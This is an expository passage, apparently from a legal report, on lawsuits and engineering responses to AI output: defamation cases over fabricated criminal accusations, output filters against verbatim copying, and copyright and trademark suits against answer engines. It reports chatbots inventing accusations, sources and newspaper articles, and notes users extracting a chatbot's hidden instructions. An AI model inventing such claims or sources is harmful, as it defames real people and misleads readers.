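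Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, 2026. The court treats him as a limited public figure, meaning someone prominent in a particular public matter, so he has to prove actual malice. His case therefore depends heavily on his complaints to Google. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he says he complained three times in 2025 and that the company privately apologized. On June 15, 2026, an overview allegedly described him as serving life without parole in a prison in Butner, North Carolina, almost exactly as another overview had a year earlier. Google had not responded to the new complaint by mid-October.

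### *Starbuck* and the missing defense

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI products. The statements included accusations of rape, a fictitious criminal record and claims that he took part in the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Starbuck alleges that the software also made up its sources. Google doesn't contend that any of the statements were true.

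In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the judge refused on July 24 to dismiss the case. Google had argued that Starbuck failed to show that anyone else received the statements, that Google acted with actual malice, or that he suffered legally recognized damage. For the purposes of the motion, Google assumed that AI output can be defamatory. The opinion does not mention Section 230.

Some of the evidence that the judge accepted is weak. Starbuck's main support for the claim that other people saw the statements is a chatbot answer saying that the chatbot had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to believe a program he accused of constant lying. The figure may well be invented, since a chatbot wouldn't ordinarily have access to such records. But a Delaware judge at this stage asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly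 succeed, and the number could have been right. For the same reason, she did not disregard another answer, which said that Google had deliberately engineered the chatbot to harm him.

Starbuck's letters to Google are more promising evidence. Google's legal department received them on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and the first of the 22 statements dates from August 14. Nobody has shown the court exactly what the letters said. If they identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have stopped those statements, the letters might help prove that Google knew the statements were false. Starbuck will eventually need clear and convincing evidence about the individuals responsible, which is much harder to get than a ruling that his case can continue. Adams made no finding against Google. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with Volokh, describes Delaware's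 pleading rules as unusually permissive.

Google has used Section 230 as a defense in search cases for years, so its decision not to raise it so far in *Starbuck* was probably deliberate. Its lawyers may think the argument would lose, or may not want to risk a ruling that also weakens the protection for ordinary search results. They could still raise it later. Google's reported arguments in Keene's case don't include immunity either, even though every overview he challenged came with a Wikipedia link.

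This supports half of the theory that liability favors quotation. If the companies themselves don't ask courts to treat generated answers as other people's information, a product that only quotes does have a legal advantage. But the companies have kept generating answers, and *Walters* suggests this is because ordinary defamation law gives a well-funded defendant several other ways to win.

American defamation law also lets companies reduce their risk more cheaply than by going back to quotation. They can display a warning. Warnings helped OpenAI on both meaning and fault in *Walters*, but the case is a poor guide to how a warning will work above a list of search results. Companies can also respond to complaints, since a complaint gives a public figure a realistic chance of proving actual malice. Finally, they can settle. Starbuck sued Meta over its chatbot before he sued Google, and after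 he and Meta settled in August 2025, he advised Meta on AI bias. A company that does all this will have dealt with its angriest critics, but its answers about other people may be no more accurate.

### Suing over careless design

In his 2023 article *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh proposed a way to hold companies responsible for errors that nobody has reported. A private person who suffered actual losses could argue that the company had been negligent in designing the software. She would not have to show that any employee knew about the false sentence.

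One precaution he suggested targets invented quotations. Suppose a chatbot writes that a newspaper called Dana Whitlock "the architect of the theft." Before displaying the answer, separate software could find the quotation marks, search the training data or the web for the quoted words, and remove the quotation if there is no match. The software could do this without determining whether Whitlock stole anything, because it would only compare text, which computers have done well for decades.

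The check has gaps. If the chatbot drops the quotation marks and writes that the newspaper described Whitlock as the theft's architect, the software has nothing to look up. The software may also find no match for a genuine quotation from a printed book or a subscription site, and remove it. A real quotation about a different Whitlock would pass. A company that courts penalize for false quotations could also train its model to use fewer quotation marks. A rule meant to make quotations reliable would then give readers more paraphrase, which is harder to check.

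A broader objection is that negligence is a vague standard for speech. Juries would have to decide how much speed or completeness a company should give up for accuracy, and a company that couldn't predict their decisions might suppress a lot of true information. The theory also helps public figures much less. As *Walters* shows, a company can know that its model sometimes makes things up without knowing that a particular answer is false. Wolf River could probably use Volokh's argument, but Keene and Starbuck would still have to prove actual malice.

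In many American states, the plaintiff in a design defect claim has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would not have cost too much or made the product much less useful. A quoting system could therefore become evidence against a generating one. Wolf River could point out that Google already shows links and snippets on the same page. If those would have answered the customer's question without accusing anyone, Google could hardly argue that the alternative was impossible to build.

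Google could reply that a snippet is a different product from a summary and can't do the same job. Quotation also isn't always safer. In 2024 an AI Overview recommended eating at least one small rock a day. Gray and Block recount in *Beyond the Search Bar* that the advice came from a satirical Onion article, which a software company had reposted because the accompanying picture showed one of its advisers. The overview left out the clues that the article was a joke, and a snippet that copied only the sentence about the rocks would have done the same.

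A plaintiff could argue more strongly for quotation in their other example. An overview stated that the chess grandmaster Hans Niemann had admitted to cheating against Magnus Carlsen, though he had always denied doing so. Gray and Block think the software probably paraphrased what Niemann had said about online games he played when he was much younger. Quoting him in full would have shown which games he meant.

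Product liability also fits physical injuries better than harm to reputation, because it traditionally compensates people for bodily injury and property damage. Even so, Quinn Emanuel expects design and duty-of-care claims to expose AI developers to more liability risk than the claims Section 230 would traditionally block.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the preliminary dispute over whether AI systems are products. Congress has not passed it and has until early January 2027 to do so. Even if Congress passed such a law, courts would still have to decide in each case whether quoting was a reasonable alternative to generating.

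### Blocked names and withdrawn products

A company worried about what its model will write about people can also block it from writing about them, as Henderson and colleagues predicted. OpenAI did this with a few names. In December 2024, Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to write "Brian Hood" or "Jonathan Turley." Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT described him as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped expose. ChatGPT had also made up a sexual harassment allegation against Turley, a law professor.

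OpenAI did not publicly explain those two blocks, though it said one of its tools had flagged a third name, "David Mayer," by mistake. Hood had threatened to sue, so fear of a lawsuit is the most likely reason for blocking his name. The block was a crude remedy. It kept ChatGPT from repeating the lie about Hood, but also from reporting that he was the whistleblower, and it affected everyone else called Brian Hood. Blocking names also protected only people whose problem had come to OpenAI's attention, not others ChatGPT might defame.

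Google's withdrawal of Gemma is more ambiguous. Gemma is a family of small models that developers can download and build into their own products. In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that Gemma had made up a rape accusation against her and supplied links that did not support it. Google soon removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, a use it had never intended. Starbuck's suit, which also concerned Gemma, was then less than two weeks old, so Google had both a legal and a political reason to act. But developers could still get the model, and nothing suggests that Google changed what Gemma would write about people.

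In January 2026 Google removed AI Overviews for some health searches after The Guardian reported that they gave misleading information. One overview gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for differences between patients, which could have led someone with liver disease to think they were healthy. Google said it did not comment on individual removals. No one's reputation was involved, so defamation law can't explain the removals. Google had also cut back AI Overviews in 2024 after earlier errors, according to Gray and Block, whose examples include advice to replace a car's "blinker fluid," which does not exist. Both episodes followed public embarrassment, so not every withdrawn answer should be counted as a response to liability.

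Some observers still expect companies' AI systems to say much less. Gray and Block thought in 2024 that AI companies might hold back if courts denied them immunity. After the Munich ruling, Manic (2026) predicted in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* that answer engines would stop naming businesses they could easily confuse with others. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because a user who sees no overview can't tell whether Google suppressed one or never produced one.

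The American cases point the other way so far. If the allegations are right, Google's products kept generating accusations against Starbuck after his lawyers had written to its legal department twice. Keene says that in late September 2026, a year into his lawsuit and two weeks after the judge let it proceed, people who searched for him were still getting AI Overviews about a criminal past. Blocking those overviews would have been the simplest way to avoid another false statement about him, but Google apparently hadn't done it.

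## Filters that stop chatbots and coding tools from repeating text

Mark Walters sued for defamation over words that no source contained, but a songwriter sues for copyright infringement because a chatbot's words match the song. When a model reproduces a text from memory, it usually gives no link, and its developer often has no license. Developers therefore use verbatim filters, which block or change output that matches existing text too closely. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot had one of the first widely used filters of this kind.

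### Copilot's choice between blocking and linking

GitHub, a Microsoft company, runs the largest site for sharing open-source code. Its Copilot tool was trained on public code from the site and suggests code as a programmer types. Open-source licenses let anyone copy the code on conditions, commonly that the copy keeps the author's name, the copyright notice and the license. If Copilot suggests copied code without these, a programmer who accepts it may unknowingly break the license.

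In June 2022, GitHub let programmers block suggestions that matched public code for at least 150 characters (only a few lines), ignoring spaces and line breaks, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). GitHub says the current system compares a suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with an index of all public repositories (project folders) on the site. Including the surrounding code lets the system catch a one-line suggestion that completes a longer copied passage.

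In August 2023 GitHub began testing an alternative called code referencing, which let programmers allow matching suggestions and see where else the code appears and under which license. In a sample log from GitHub, the match is a beginner's exercise called FizzBuzz, and one of the listed files carries the GPL-3.0 license. That license generally requires anyone who distributes a program containing the code to release the whole program on the same terms, so a company selling software would want to know about the match.

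GitHub (2023) reported that matches made up less than 1% of Copilot's suggestions and occurred mostly in empty or nearly empty files, where Copilot has little of the programmer's own code to build on. This is the company's own figure, and 1% could still mean a match or two a day for someone who sees 200 suggestions daily. The matching code often appeared in dozens or hundreds of repositories, sometimes under conflicting licenses.

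Blocking keeps the copied passage out of the programmer's file, but the programmer never learns who wrote it. A link to the matching code lets the programmer credit the author, follow the license, or use the original library instead of copying part of it. But when hundreds of repositories contain the same lines, a list of them doesn't show who wrote the lines first. GitHub's index leaves out private repositories and code stored elsewhere, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. In the code editor, GitHub doesn't check suggestions that the programmer has altered.

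GitHub's newer coding agent, which carries out a task without a programmer approving each line, links to matching code but doesn't block it. According to *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent keeps matches and highlights them in its log even if the customer has chosen to block them. This gives the customer more information than blocking would, but only if someone reads the log.

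### What remains of *Doe v. GitHub*

In 2022 several programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI under Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing or altering copyright management information, such as an author's name or license terms. They argued that Copilot did this whenever it reproduced their code without the license.

The programmers' early complaint described output that was identical to one plaintiff's code except for "cosmetic" differences, according to an order of the Northern District of California (2024). The trial judge dismissed the DMCA claim for good that summer because the programmers hadn't shown that the tools were likely to produce identical work, according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed* (2024). On that reasoning, a tool that changed a few characters in everything it copied would have been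 safer from the claim than one that copied exactly.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on September 16, 2026, but its reasoning depends less on exact matching. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026), the court held that Copilot creates a new work that never had the author's name on it, rather than removing the name from an existing copy. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), from a technology trade group that supported the defendants in court, notes that close similarity can still be evidence that someone removed information such as the author's name. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also filed a brief against the claim. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) calls the ruling a win for programmers, although the plaintiffs were also programmers.

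Two claims for breach of contract remain. The appeal didn't concern ordinary copyright infringement, so the ruling doesn't settle whether it is infringement for a model to reproduce someone's code from memory. The ruling weakens one legal reason to attach a name and license to such code, but the licenses themselves still provide another.

### Song lyrics and short quotations

A link to the original code can help a programmer comply with an open-source license because the license permits copying under certain conditions. But naming a songwriter doesn't give a chatbot permission to reproduce the lyrics, so developers have much more reason to block lyrics than to attribute them.

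In October 2023 a group of music publishers sued Anthropic over the lyrics of 499 songs (*Concord v. Anthropic*). They asked for a court order requiring the company to keep its guardrails, the measures that stop its chatbot Claude from reproducing lyrics. In December 2024 Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails and apply them to future models, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation* (2024). The judge approved the agreement on January 2, 2025, Quinn Emanuel reports. The agreement did not settle whether Claude had infringed any copyrights.

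The guardrails then became evidence against Anthropic. In October 2025 the judge let the publishers pursue claims that Anthropic was responsible for its users' infringement. She gave weight to their argument that Anthropic must have known users were asking for lyrics, because it had built guardrails against them before the lawsuit, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic*. Henderson and colleagues had worried that Section 230 could discourage companies from building guardrails in a similar way. Anthropic says the publishers dropped those claims in April 2026, the night before it filed its own request for summary judgment (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

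The publishers' remaining claims cover Claude's training and its output, which they say includes exact lyrics, distorted versions and newly written substitutes. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), the publishers now say that Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued, which seems inconsistent with their earlier argument. Anthropic answers that it has long had guardrails and later strengthened them. It also argues that the person who asks for a lyric is the infringer, and that the publishers' own agents wrote many of the prompts.

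At a hearing on October 21, 2026, the judge suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She later complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She had not ruled by late October. If she allows reworked lyrics but not exact ones, developers will have a reason to block models from quoting songs while still letting them rewrite songs.

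Developers also limit quotation through written instructions to the model, which are less reliable than separate filtering software because the model may not follow them. In an example from the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, a user requests copyrighted lyrics, and the model declines to give the full text and offers a summary. In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison described instructions that users had extracted from Claude's search tool. The instructions allowed one quotation of fewer than 15 words per answer, prohibited quoting lyrics, and restricted long summaries that could replace the original.

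A limit like that can make quotations misleading. The newspaper's two sentences about the jury verdict and Dana Whitlock total 16 words. A chatbot limited to fewer than 15 would have to paraphrase part of the passage or leave out a sentence, possibly the second, which clears her.

### How a filter helps defend the training

Preventing copied output also helps a company defend the way it trained its model, and that defense matters far more to the company than a claim over any one song. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco held that training language models on books was fair use. In both cases, the writers who sued had not shown that users received substantial copies.

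In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books. Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and its users. Judge William Alsup assumed that the model had memorized parts of the books and still found the training to be fair use, but he did not excuse the pirated copies that Anthropic had kept in a central library. He wrote that if users had seen infringing output, the authors "would have a different case". Ritti (2025), in *Claude ‘guardrails’ spare Anthropic from thornier inquiry in US copyright case*, points out that the U.S. Copyright Office had emphasized guardrails in a report the month before.

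In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta's expert could not get its Llama models to produce more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts meant to extract memorized text. Judge Vince Chhabria therefore rejected the argument that Llama let people read the books without buying them. He ruled for Meta mainly because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of market harm, and he warned that authors with better evidence might win. The plaintiffs have since asked him for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

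Neither the judge in *Bartz* nor the judge in *Kadrey* had to decide whether training would still be fair use if the model's output contained copies. The music publishers in *Concord* therefore argue that these rulings don't protect Anthropic from their claims, because they have examples of Claude reproducing lyrics. Together, these cases give developers a strong reason to filter output, even though the guardrails in *Concord* briefly helped the publishers.

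### Lyrics inside the model

A filter may not be enough to avoid liability in Germany. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them word for word in answer to simple questions. On November 11, 2025, a Munich court largely upheld GEMA's claims, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

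TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* explains that the court found infringement in both the output and the model itself. The court regarded memorized lyrics as copies stored in the model, and blocking the output does not remove those copies. If this reasoning stands, a developer would have to license the lyrics, keep them out of the training data, or find a way to stop the model from memorizing them. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output because simple questions were enough to produce it. Anthropic argues the opposite in *Concord*.

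The court ruled against OpenAI over the lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced accurately. ChatGPT had also produced altered lyrics and attributed them to the real authors, but the court dismissed GEMA's claim that this violated the authors' personality rights.

Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* reports that the case is now before Munich's higher regional court. It was still on appeal at the end of July 2026, when *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported that GEMA had also won against the music generator Suno.

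### Checking each proposed word

Copilot's filter checks a finished suggestion. A filter can also work while the model is writing. Ippolito, Choquette and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built one called MemFree, which checks each word before the model adds it. (Like the model, it really works with tokens.)

The developer first chooses a length, here six words, and lists every run of six consecutive words in the protected text. The newspaper's sentence "A jury found the company liable for stealing trade secrets" has ten words, so it contains five such runs. Suppose the model has written "A jury found the company" and proposes "liable" as the next word. The filter adds "liable" to the previous five words and rejects it because the resulting run is on the list. The model then proposes its next choice, "responsible",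 and the filter accepts it because "A jury found the company responsible" isn't on the list.

A full list for a large training set would take up a lot of memory. MemFree therefore uses a Bloom filter, a table of m bits that all start at zero. For each listed run of words, k different formulas each calculate a position in the table, and the software changes the bits at those positions to one. To check a new run, it calculates the positions in the same way. If any of those bits is still zero, the run can't be on the list. If they are all one, the run is probably on the list, but other runs may have set those bits by coincidence. With N runs in the table, the chance of such a false alarm is about

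(1 − e^(−kN/m))^k.

A Bloom filter with ten bits per run of text and seven hash functions wrongly flags about 0.8% of the runs that are not on its list, and a list of a billion runs takes up 1.25 gigabytes. The filter never misses a run that is on the list, and a false alarm only makes the model use another word.

### Near copies and the cost of filtering

In the example, the filter now blocks nothing more, because every remaining run of six words includes "responsible" and so isn't on the list. The model's finished sentence is "A jury found the company responsible for stealing trade secrets." The filter has worked as intended, but nine of the ten words still come from the newspaper.

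Ippolito and colleagues found this weakness in practice. MemFree stopped every exact match, yet models still produced memorized text with small changes. This happened sometimes with the original prompt and sometimes after the researchers changed its style, for example by writing it in capital letters. They tested several language models and Copilot. These systems are now old, but any filter that looks only for exact matches has the same weakness.

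The filter also doesn't check meaning. If the model had ranked "blameless" second, the filter would have let it through. A good model is unlikely to rank such a word second, but names, dates and doses often have no accurate synonym, so blocking the right word can make the answer false.

Newer measurements suggest that a filter with a limited list has little effect on ordinary use. In *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026), such a filter reduced the share of memorized protected text that a model reproduced from about 42% to 2%, while intervening at only about 1% of steps. It never intervened on 850 ordinary prompts, so the answers were unaffected. But this result applies to works on the list. A filter that covered much of the web would also block common phrases, such as the six-word "at the end of the day", unless the developer required longer matches, which would let more copying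 through.

Researchers have begun to measure near copies too. *CopyShield* (2026) tests defenses on a model trained further on five public-domain books. It classifies an answer as literal copying if it reproduces more than half of a reference passage word for word, and uses a separate similarity score to detect close paraphrase. It also checks whether the model still answers legitimate questions, because a defense that refuses everything is useless. The literal measure favors developers because an answer that copied 45% of a passage exactly would pass, although the similarity score might still detect the copying.

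Whether the remaining leaks matter legally may depend on how hard they are to get. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticizes an experiment for not reporting the cost of extracting text from books. Generating 100 book-length outputs for each of 81 books would take about 810 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that is $100 per book, which makes extraction an impractical way to avoid buying a novel. The Second Circuit reasoned similarly about Google's book snippets. A song lyric that appears after one simple question is a much better substitute for the original.

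Other methods reduce copying without looking for matches. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) keeps a model's word choices close to those of a second model trained on permissively licensed text, which makes long copied passages less likely even if nobody has listed the works in advance.

### Harder to trace

When a chatbot recites a newspaper sentence without a link, the reader can still search for it. Searching for the ten words about the jury in quotation marks would probably lead to the article, where the reader would learn from the next sentence that nobody has accused Whitlock. Once the filter has replaced "liable", the same kind of search finds nothing. A search without quotation marks might still find the article if only one word has changed, but probably not if the whole sentence has been paraphrased. When the search fails, the reader can't tell whether the statement came from a newspaper,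 a gossip site or no source at all.

Exact copies also help outsiders find out what a company used to train its model. One programmer in *Doe v. GitHub* argued that certain details of his code appeared in no other file on GitHub, so Copilot could only have learned them from his. The music publishers use the lyrics Claude produced as evidence against Anthropic. A filter that works well removes this kind of evidence, although the model may still contain the memorized text.

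A filter has to find matching text before it can block it, so the software can also use the match to identify the source. GitHub uses matches to show programmers where the code appears, and researchers have built tools that trace a chatbot's output to its training text. If a chatbot's output matched a news report, the chatbot could quote a sentence and link to the article, which would often be fair use in the United States. Copyright law gives developers much less room to quote songs, because a few lines may be a large part of the work.

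## Answer engines that cite their sources, and the copyright suits against them

Answer engines such as Perplexity and ChatGPT search fetch web pages, write an answer from them and link to them. Their developers have mostly given reasons other than fear of lawsuits for the links, although if that fear pushed AI companies toward attribution, the effect should be visible in these products. Publishers have still sued several of the developers over the articles their products link to.

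### Why the first systems gave sources

*WebGPT* (2021) describes one of the first such systems, a research project at OpenAI. It was a version of the language model GPT-3 that could search the web, open pages and save passages before writing an answer with references. OpenAI trained the model partly on people's judgments of which answers were better, and people who can't tell whether an answer is true tend to reward one that sounds right. The references were meant to help these people by showing them the supporting passages, which made answers much easier to judge. The acknowledgments credit Dario Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, with suggesting work on factual inaccuracy.

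DeepMind's GopherCite, introduced in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), relied more on quotation. It wrote an answer in its own words and attached an exact quotation from a page it had retrieved. Special syntax marked the start of the quotation, after which the model could only reproduce text from the retrieved documents. If it had already quoted "Nobody has accused Whitlock of" from the newspaper report about Dana Whitlock, the only word it could add would be "anything". The MemFree filter does the opposite, rejecting a word because it would continue a copied passage. Human raters then judged whether GopherCite's answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it.

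This is close to the design that Henderson and colleagues expected liability law to encourage, but the GopherCite researchers chose it to help users and raters evaluate answers. Both systems were research projects, so their developers had little liability to avoid. Both also came before the first defamation threats over ChatGPT and the first newspaper suits against AI companies.

Companies gave similar reasons when they turned the idea into products. Perplexity launched its answer engine in December 2022, and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, has compared its citations to those in academic papers. Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023. Jordi Ribas, the executive in charge of search, said that Bing's index gave the language model recent information and reduced its errors. He also said that links let users verify answers and that Microsoft wanted to keep sending visitors to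 publishers. OpenAI emphasized timely answers and its work with publishers when it launched ChatGPT search in October 2024.

User trust and relations with publishers explain why these products show links better than the need for current information or fewer errors does. Those two needs explain why the products retrieve pages, but a system can read this morning's news and answer without naming a source. Links do help somewhat with errors, because they let users catch some of those that remain.

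Lawsuits don't appear in any of these explanations. Companies may have worried about them privately, but the clearest sign of legal caution came in July 2023, when OpenAI switched off an early ChatGPT browsing feature because it could print the full text of a page on request. OpenAI said it wanted to do right by content owners, and it brought the feature back that autumn. Copyright probably influenced the decision to switch it off, but that decision reduced copying and had nothing to do with adding links. There is little evidence that the law caused companies to adopt retrieval and citation.

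### Copying before and after the question

Retrieval creates legal risks of its own. An answer engine may copy the newspaper's report into an index before anyone asks about Whitlock, copy it again into the model's context window when someone does, and then copy parts of it into the answer. A publisher can object to each of these steps, and to any invented statement attributed to it.

| What the software does | Example | What a court has to decide |
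|---|---|---|
| Copies at input | It stores the whole report | Whether the company needed permission to copy it |
| Copies in the answer | It prints several paragraphs of the report | Whether the quotation is too long |
| Summarizes closely | It follows the report's order and phrasing with a few words changed | Whether it took the journalist's expression or only the facts |
| Attributes falsely | It invents an accusation and credits the newspaper | Whether readers would think the newspaper was behind it |

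Linking to an article can help its publisher prove copyright infringement. The plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant had access to the work, and a company whose product links to the article will struggle to deny that.

Tobitt (2025) reports in *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere* that fourteen publishers, including The Guardian, Forbes and The Atlantic, sued the Canadian AI company Cohere in February 2025. Cohere sells its Command language models to businesses. It asked the judge to dismiss the claim about "substitutive summaries", which readers can use instead of the article. The News/Media Alliance, the publishers' trade group, points out that Cohere did not seek to dismiss the claims about copying articles for training, crawling for retrieval or word-for-word output.

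Cohere argued that its summaries restated an article's facts in new sentences and copied little or none of the wording. On November 13, 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon let the claim proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) explains that she agreed anyone may use the facts, but copyright can protect a journalist's original way of presenting them. The publishers alleged that Command copied phrases and imitated the articles' organization, style and punctuation. Cohere also said any copying was too slight to matter, but the judge declined to set a minimum amount.

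It is unclear how far the ruling applies to summaries written entirely in new words. Of the 75 examples the publishers submitted, 50 allegedly contained word-for-word copying and 25 mixed copying with close paraphrase, so none was pure paraphrase. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025) suggests that Cohere may have meant summaries without copied passages, but the judge did not read its argument that way.

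The publishers' investigators produced the examples, and Cohere says they had to break its terms of service to do so. The judge accepted the examples at this early stage. According to the blog, the investigators' methods will probably matter much more later in the case, because output that only a skilled investigator can extract shows little about what ordinary users receive.

The judge also thought Cohere's marketing could show that it encouraged its users to infringe. The company had promoted Command as a way to keep up with the latest news, and its free online demonstration was pre-filled with a request to summarize technology news. The case has since moved to the exchange of evidence. Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies* reports that a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to disclose how their own newsrooms use AI.

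### The suits against Perplexity

The New York Post and Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, sued Perplexity in October 2024, and The New York Times sued it in December 2025. Both suits accuse Perplexity of copying articles to feed its answer engine and of reproducing or closely summarizing them in its answers. Dow Jones also complained that Perplexity invited users to "skip the links". Links do little for a newspaper if the product's main appeal is that readers don't need to click them. In August 2025 a New York judge refused to dismiss the Dow Jones suit or move it to another court, but did not decide whether Perplexity had infringed copyright.

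CNN has also sued Perplexity. Perplexity has asked the judge to narrow the suit, arguing that it can't be liable for automated answers to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. Anthropic makes a similar argument about song lyrics. This argument would work better for the owner of a photocopier, because a customer chooses which pages to copy. Perplexity's users may only ask a question, and its software then selects the articles and determines how much of their wording to use.

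A company can also get into legal trouble just for how it obtained a text. The discussion site Reddit accuses SerpApi, which collects search results, of illegally scraping Reddit's content to sell to Perplexity. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that a Manhattan judge mostly refused to dismiss the case. According to Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, the judge found it plausible that Perplexity had conspired to get around access controls. If Reddit proves that, Perplexity can't defend itself by showing that its answers were accurate, short or in its own words.

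Publishers have also begun to sue companies that supply search results to AI companies. The New York Times and several regional newspapers accuse Brave, which runs a browser and a search engine, of acting as a "dealer" in scraped articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. An AI company that buys its search results may therefore depend on copying that a court could stop.

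### False credit to a newspaper

The publishers also allege that when Command's retrieval feature was off and a user asked for a specific article, Command often made one up and put the publisher's name on it. They sued over this under trademark law, which can prevent a company from using another's name in a way likely to confuse people about who produced or approved something. Dow Jones and The New York Times make similar claims against Perplexity.

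Cohere relied on nominative fair use, a defense that lets people use a trademark to refer to its owner, as when a chatbot accurately says that The Guardian published an article. The judge in *Cohere* doubted that the defense would cover invented articles, though she left the question open. She thought readers might believe the publishers had written them, especially since publishers had announced licensing deals with other AI companies. Each new deal gives readers more reason to assume that a newspaper named in a chatbot's answer agreed to the use of its name.

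Suppose a chatbot writes "The newspaper reported that Whitlock faced accusations of stealing trade secrets." Whitlock might sue for defamation, and the newspaper might bring a trademark claim because the chatbot credited it with a report it never published. If the chatbot leaves out the newspaper's name, the newspaper loses its claim but Whitlock's remains, and readers lose information that could have helped them discover the error. Thompson Coburn's *Cited And Indicted* (2025), a law firm's commentary on *Cohere*, treats such false credits as a trademark problem in their own right.

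The trademark risk comes from false attribution, so a company can reduce it by checking that the source exists and contains the statement. Command allegedly made up articles when retrieval was switched off and it had no article text to use. Trademark law therefore gives companies a reason to retrieve and check sources, but naming fewer sources is also an easy way to comply.

### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

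In July 2023 a Hungarian website reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarize the article. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the summary included two details that were not in the article: a pool 25 meters long, 15 meters wide and 5 meters deep, and critics who feared for the dolphins and the environment.

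The website's owner, Like Company, sued Google in Hungary under the European press publishers' right and doesn't claim copyright in the articles. The Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice how the press publishers' right applies to chatbots, and Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion on November 3, 2026. The Court of Justice's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), sets out his test.

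Szpunar thinks a chatbot can infringe the right by obtaining an article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall, or by reusing the article's form of expression so recognizably that the user no longer needs to read the original. Facts remain free to use, so an answer that says only that Kozsó wants to bring dolphins to the lake would be lawful if Gemini had obtained the article lawfully. An answer that retold the article in nearly the same way might not be, even with some of the words changed. Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly agree to this use when they put articles online for free.

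By this test, Like Company's own example probably doesn't infringe. Gemini's answer was a poor substitute for the article partly because so much of it was wrong. A careful summary that kept close to the article would have carried more legal risk. The publishers' right protects the investment in producing the news and gives readers no remedy for a false summary. A company that tries only to avoid infringing this right could move its answers further from the original wording and make them less accurate unless it checks them well.

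Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if the infringing use is inherent in its business model, or if the provider has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent that use. Google therefore couldn't shift responsibility to the user who entered the prompt. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* treats the opinion as a signal that developers should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles. Developers could block long verbatim matches, but Szpunar's test also covers close paraphrase, which such a filter would miss.

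The judges heard the case in March 2026 and are still deliberating, according to Digital Policy Alert. Szpunar advised them not to answer the Hungarian court's questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He added that EU law generally permits such training under an exception for text and data mining.

### Paying publishers

Some American publishers tried antitrust law instead. Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone and Variety, said that Google's AI Overviews had reduced their traffic and revenue. They argued that to appear in search results, they effectively had to let Google use their content in the overviews. Rao (2026) reports in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* that Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both suits in the fall of 2026. He held that the companies had only an expectation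 that Google would send them visitors, and that "an expectation is not an agreement". He expressed some sympathy but thought Congress or regulators might be better suited to address the problem. He did not decide whether the overviews infringe copyright.

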